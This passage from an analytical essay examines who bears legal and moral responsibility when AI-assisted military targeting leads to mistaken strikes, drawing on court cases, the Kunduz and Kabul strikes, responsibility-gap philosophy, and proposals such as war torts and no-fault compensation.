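Both tests require a crime by a subordinate. Software can't commit a crime, and if the approver made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Assaad and Dorsey stress that command responsibility persists whatever the technology or its degree of autonomy. They are right that commanders must still verify targets and weigh civilian harm, but a commander can fail in those duties without meeting the conditions for criminal guilt.

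A prosecutor might instead accuse the commander directly. The Rome Statute treats people as intending a consequence if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who has read the invented system's test results knows that about ten strikes a day will hit civilian buildings, so the prosecutor could argue that the commander intends those ten. The argument is probably too broad, because any general who has run a large air campaign has known that some strikes would be mistaken. The commander also believes that each individual building is very likely military. No international court appears to have decided whether knowing an error rate can amount to intent.

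Time pressure is a better reason for blaming the commander. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armies can't excuse missing precautions by citing a shortage of time they created. If an approver had 20 seconds because the commander wanted 1,000 strikes that day, the relevant decision was the commander's. This reasoning helps show that the army broke its duty to take precautions, but a criminal court would still have to find that the commander had the required state of mind.

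### The official who accepted the residual risk

The official's signature is the clearest evidence in the case, since it shows that a named person knew the predicted error rate and accepted it. But accepting too much risk isn't an offence in itself. Helping someone else commit a war crime is an offence, but only if there was a war crime.

A civil claim in the United States would also fail. Federal law shields officials from personal negligence suits over their official work and makes the government the defendant instead. The government keeps its immunity for policy choices, combat activities in wartime and injuries suffered abroad. In practice, only the official's superiors can impose a penalty, and they may have wanted the system as much as the official did.

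British law has left more room for claims about decisions made before a battle. In 2003 a British tank crew near Basra mistook another British tank for an enemy and fired on it, killing two soldiers. Survivors and relatives argued that the Ministry of Defence should have provided better identification equipment and training. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court let the claims proceed and refused to extend the immunity for combat decisions to all earlier planning and procurement. Accepting a targeting system's risk months before a strike is a similar decision. But the claimants in that case were British soldiers and their families, to whom the ministry owed duties as an employer, and a family in an enemy city would find it much harder to bring such a claim.

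### The developer

American defence contractors have long relied on preemption, the argument that federal law displaces the state negligence laws people normally use to sue companies. The main case on equipment is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), about a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards. The Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that only the manufacturer knew about.

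Lower courts later went further and blocked almost any claim against a contractor working under military command in a war. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on 22 April 2026. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was severely injured in 2016 when he confronted a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor, and the army concluded that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. The majority held that federal law doesn't block a claim over conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised.

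The outcome of a complaint now depends largely on who made the decision that caused the harm. The table applies this reasoning to complaints that families of those killed in the school might make. The outcomes are guesses, because no court has applied the ruling to targeting software.

| Complaint against the company | Whose decision it was | Is preemption likely? |
|---|---|---|
| The system nominates too many buildings to check | The army specified 1,000 a day | Yes |
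| The screen hid the detector's 60% confidence | The contract didn't say what the screen should show | Less likely, unless the army approved the design |
| The company replaced the language model without a retest | The contract required the retest | Unlikely |
| An ordinary commercial model left the school out of its summary | The company designed the model for all its customers | Less likely, because *Boyle* generally doesn't protect stock products |

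In an example from *Boyle* that the justices used again in *Hencely*, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The manufacturer can then obey both the contract and a state law that requires a safety feature. Similarly, a company can usually deliver 1,000 target nominations a day and still show on the screen how confident the detector was.

A company would answer that the army saw the screen every day and kept using it. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense* expects a similar argument when Hencely's case returns to the lower courts, where Fluor may say that the government expressly or tacitly approved Fluor's conduct. In the dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that such trials would let juries judge military decisions and let lawyers demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. His objection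 is stronger for a targeting system than for base security, because an approver decided to bomb the school, and even the majority accepted that a state-law claim might be preempted if it challenged the military's own decision.

After the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the people killed sued the United States and the makers of the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. *Hencely* makes it harder to dismiss every such case automatically, but a court could still distinguish the two cases because the ship's crew had authority to fire. Foreign families would also have to find an American court with jurisdiction, show that the software caused the deaths despite the approver's decision, and overcome the government's privilege to withhold state secrets. If they won, taxpayers might still pay,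 since the Pentagon can agree to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work.

### The state

States are responsible for what their armed forces do, and a claimant doesn't have to identify a guilty soldier. Nor can a state avoid responsibility by showing that each employee behaved reasonably, if the organisation as a whole left a school listed as a barracks for six years and didn't make feasible checks. State responsibility therefore suits mistakes to which many people contributed. Lawyers still dispute whether a state breaks the law when it makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target after taking every feasible precaution.

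The larger problem is finding a court, because the International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The families would need their government to sue for them, as Iran did over the airliner. The two governments settled in 1996, almost eight years after the missile hit, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. Many governments are unwilling to bring such a case and have no treaty that would let them.

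National courts occasionally hold states responsible for mistaken strikes. In November 2022, a district court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had unlawfully bombed a walled farmstead in Afghanistan in 2007. The judges found that the Dutch state hadn't given enough information to show why a commander could reasonably have treated the farmstead as a military target. An American court would almost certainly have dismissed the same claim against the United States at the start.

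### The Kunduz hospital and the Kabul car

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières. DW's *US military* (2016) reports 42 dead and about 37 wounded. The crew meant to hit an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away. According to the military's inquiry, the aircraft had taken off without the no-strike list loaded, and the coordinates the crew entered led to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that matched a spoken description. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the no-strike list but didn't notice the match. A simple program that compared the coordinates with the list could have raised an alarm.

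According to CENTCOM (2016), the US command responsible for the region, the inquiry involved three generals from outside Afghanistan, more than 65 witnesses and over 3,000 pages of evidence. The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved in the strike had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But none of them had known the building was a hospital, and CENTCOM said the term "war crimes" is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Common Dreams (2016) reports that human rights groups called the outcome an affront to justice.

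Sixteen people, including a general, faced possible disciplinary measures over the Afghan hospital strike. The penalties included reprimands and removal from command, but no one was court-martialed. *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* (Eckel, 2016) reports that the Pentagon rejected calls for an independent investigation. The Pentagon made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. The fault was on record, but these measures were much less than the survivors wanted.

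On 29 August 2021 a US drone destroyed a car in a family's courtyard in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had watched the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for eight hours and interpreted his errands as preparations for a bombing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the mistaken strike to errors in carrying it out, confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and poor communication. A child was visible on video two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike that killed 10*.

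Lieutenant General Sami Said of the Air Force, who investigated the Kabul drone strike, found no violation of the law of war. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him as describing "an aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. In December the Pentagon's spokesman said that two senior commanders had recommended changes to procedures but no punishments, and that the defence secretary had accepted their advice (U.S. Department of Defense, *Pentagon Press Secretary John F. Kirby Holds a Press Briefing*).

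Officially, nobody was at fault for the Kabul strike. Outsiders couldn't test that conclusion because the Pentagon classified the report and published only a one-page summary (Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report*). Relatives can therefore suspect negligence they cannot prove in a death the army considers an accident. The Pentagon also promised the family money but had still not paid as of May 2023, according to The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023). Such payments are discretionary expressions of sympathy, so relatives have no legal right to them (Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021)).

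### What AI changes

Neither inquiry blamed AI in its published findings, so these gaps did not begin with it. The Kabul strike shows how reasonable-looking steps by many people can end in a death for which the army blames nobody. AI adds more steps, and some of the people involved may never meet. The engineer who chose the training images, the employee who updated the language model and the person who approved the strike might all have followed their instructions. But the army may still be at fault for fielding software without adequate tests, even if nobody made an obvious mistake on the day of the strike.

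AI's main effect on responsibility is probably to make fault harder to prove. In Kabul, the main obstacle was military secrecy. Human Rights Watch points out that with AI, models that give no readable reasons and companies' trade secrets can also hide the cause of an error. The military could not say whether AI had supported the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A good audit trail could instead make fault easier to prove than it was for older strikes, where investigators had to rely more on witnesses' memories.

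Whether recorded fault leads to any consequences is a political matter, and AI affects it mainly by increasing the number of cases. The commander in Afghanistan approved the Kunduz investigation 49 days after the strike. If the hypothetical army investigated each of its ten daily mistakes as thoroughly, it would have about 490 inquiries open at once. Assigning three generals to each would require about 1,470, considerably more than the total number of generals and admirals in the US military.

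### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers think that AI creates a deeper gap that no inquiry could close. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so neither its makers nor its users can foresee or control everything it does.
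3. The machine can't be responsible either. Sparrow's reason is that punishing someone requires that they can suffer, and a machine can't.
4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Sparrow adds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control fully but aren't responsible adults themselves.

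Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose their own targets. The hypothetical system only recommends targets, and an approver can always refuse, so the premise about control looks false here. It becomes more plausible if the approver has 20 seconds and no other evidence, because an approver who could not have discovered the mistake had no good reason to stop the strike, despite being able to.

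The usual reply rejects the first premise. People don't have to foresee a particular accident to be responsible for it, as long as they could foresee accidents of that kind. An airline that knows an engine fails once in every hundred flights is responsible for a crash if it keeps flying, even though it can't predict which flight will crash. *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (Schulzke, 2013) similarly argues that commanders and developers share responsibility for autonomous weapons because they determine the conditions in which the weapons act. The reply is very strong here because somebody chose to field the invented system despite its error rate.

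The reply is weaker for an army that did everything well. Suppose its system met the threshold in honest tests, several people checked the school with independent evidence, and they were all wrong. Someone is responsible for taking the risk, but the risk was reasonable, and blaming them for the children's deaths seems unfair. Sparrow would count this as a gap. One could also call it a tragic accident, like the death of a child who runs in front of a careful driver. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), finds it unclear why such gaps are a moral problem. Even if he is right about blame, the families have lost just as much and may deserve compensation whether or not anyone deserves punishment.

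### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when a complex automated system fails, the operator takes the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

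A later example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. US investigators criticised the safety driver for looking away from the road, but also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided the company wasn't criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

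The approver in the invented army is in a similar position, and the log shows their name next to the word "approved". A detailed audit trail could make this worse if it recorded every click by the approver but not the meeting at which commanders chose the number of reviews. Investigators therefore need records of the staffing decisions and the risk acceptance in the same file as the audit trail.

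Elish argues that people with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, but this doesn't fit every military case. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon attributed the mistake to failures of process and punished nobody. After the 2015 Kunduz strike, a general was among the 16 people disciplined. Superiors may protect a soldier because punishing that soldier would invite questions about the orders he or she followed. The person who approved a strike might be more exposed if the supplier, the army and the government all preferred to call it "human error".

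### Liability without fault in the nuclear industry

Nuclear law offers a way to compensate people without settling who was to blame. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions of the 1960s, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for damage from an accident even if it did nothing wrong. Victims need to prove only that the accident caused their loss. They claim against the operator alone, and it must carry insurance or other financial security. In return, the operator can usually cap its total liability, and suppliers are mostly protected from claims.

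Japan has a similar law, but it doesn't cap the operator's liability. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the plant's operator, TEPCO, paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, with substantial government help. Courts acquitted its former executives of criminal negligence. Victims didn't have to wait for those verdicts, and they would have received nothing if compensation had required a conviction.

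For targeting, the state that uses the system is the natural equivalent of the operator. It chooses the city, the number of strikes and the approvers' hours, and it can pay. To claim compensation, families would not need to understand a neural network or prove what an approver was thinking. The main drawback of protecting suppliers from liability is that a developer would have less reason to fix a misleading screen, though an army could reserve the right in its contracts to recover money from a careless supplier.

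The analogy to nuclear liability is limited because even this system, the best-known example of liability without fault, excludes war. The Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage exempts operators from paying for damage caused directly by armed conflict, partly because nobody could insure the risk.

### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed filling this gap with "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation in a civil case. *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) argued that states should be responsible for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty of a war crime. *War Torts* (2022) extended the idea to civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks. Under the broader version, al-Rawi's family would not have had to argue about whether AI contributed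 to the strike, which would have helped them greatly.

In the hazard analysis, the invented army killed 80 civilians a day in mistaken strikes and another 190 in strikes on lawful targets. If it owed $100,000 for each death, an invented figure, it would pay $8 million a day for the deaths in mistaken strikes and $27 million a day for all 270 deaths. Cutting mistaken strikes from ten a day to one would save $7.2 million a day, enough to pay many investigators.

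Actual payments are far too small to have this effect. The military reportedly paid $6,000 for each death at Kunduz. At that rate, 80 deaths would cost $480,000, less than one Tomahawk missile. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for such payments worldwide, which would cover the invented army's mistaken strikes for about six days.

One objection is that a rich state might treat the payments as permission to kill civilians. Crootof's proposal would leave criminal law in place, so paying would not excuse a deliberate attack. Another objection is that the payments might never influence the people who choose targets. A commander has little reason to care about a bill that the treasury pays two years later, so the payments would have to come out of the army's own budget to change its behaviour much.

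Requiring the attacker to pay compensation for every civilian death could also reward a defender who hides launchers among families. That is a good reason to begin with compensation for mistaken strikes, where no launcher was present. Some claims may be false, especially when the enemy controls the hospital records, so an independent assessor would need to review them.

The biggest obstacle to such a treaty is that the states that carry out the most air strikes would owe the most money, so they have little reason to sign. A national law is more realistic. The United States already pays some foreigners for accidents its forces cause abroad under the Foreign Claims Act of 1942, but the act excludes claims arising from combat. Congress could create a similar right to compensation for civilians whose homes US forces bombed by mistake, without waiting for other countries to agree.

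### When missing safety documents count as evidence

Records of tests and accepted risks can help prove fault, so an army or a supplier might feel safer not keeping them. For example, an official who never asks for a system's error rate leaves no record of having accepted ten mistaken strikes a day. To remove this incentive, courts would have to treat missing records at least as seriously as damaging ones.

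*Hencely* gives suppliers some reason to keep hazard records. A company that never made the records its contract required under MIL-STD-882E has departed from its instructions, and the justices refused to protect Fluor for that kind of conduct. A supplier that relies on *Boyle* has a further reason to keep its files, because it has to show that it warned the government about dangers it knew of. The families would still have to prove that the missing analysis made a difference, for example by showing that an ordinary hazard review would have found the six-year-old entries.

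Courts distinguish between losing a document and never writing it. When someone loses electronic records they should have kept for a case, US federal rules let a jury assume the contents were unfavourable only if the person meant to keep them from the other side. That rule doesn't cover a safety case that never existed. Its absence can still suggest negligence if careful organisations normally write one. A supplier would respond that no main safety standard deals specifically with target-nominating software.

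International judges faced similar difficulties in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the area where any direct evidence would be. But Britain refused to hand over naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it. An army that classified its safety case might be treated the same way.

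A legislature could put the burden of proof on the state. If the army could not produce test results for the version it had used, a record of who accepted the risk, and the approver's log, a court or claims body would presume that it had failed to take feasible precautions. The army could rebut this by showing the files to a judge in private. The family of a child killed in a mistaken strike would then no longer need to obtain the army's secrets to win a claim. The presumption could not be used to send anyone to prison, because criminal courts have to presume innocence.
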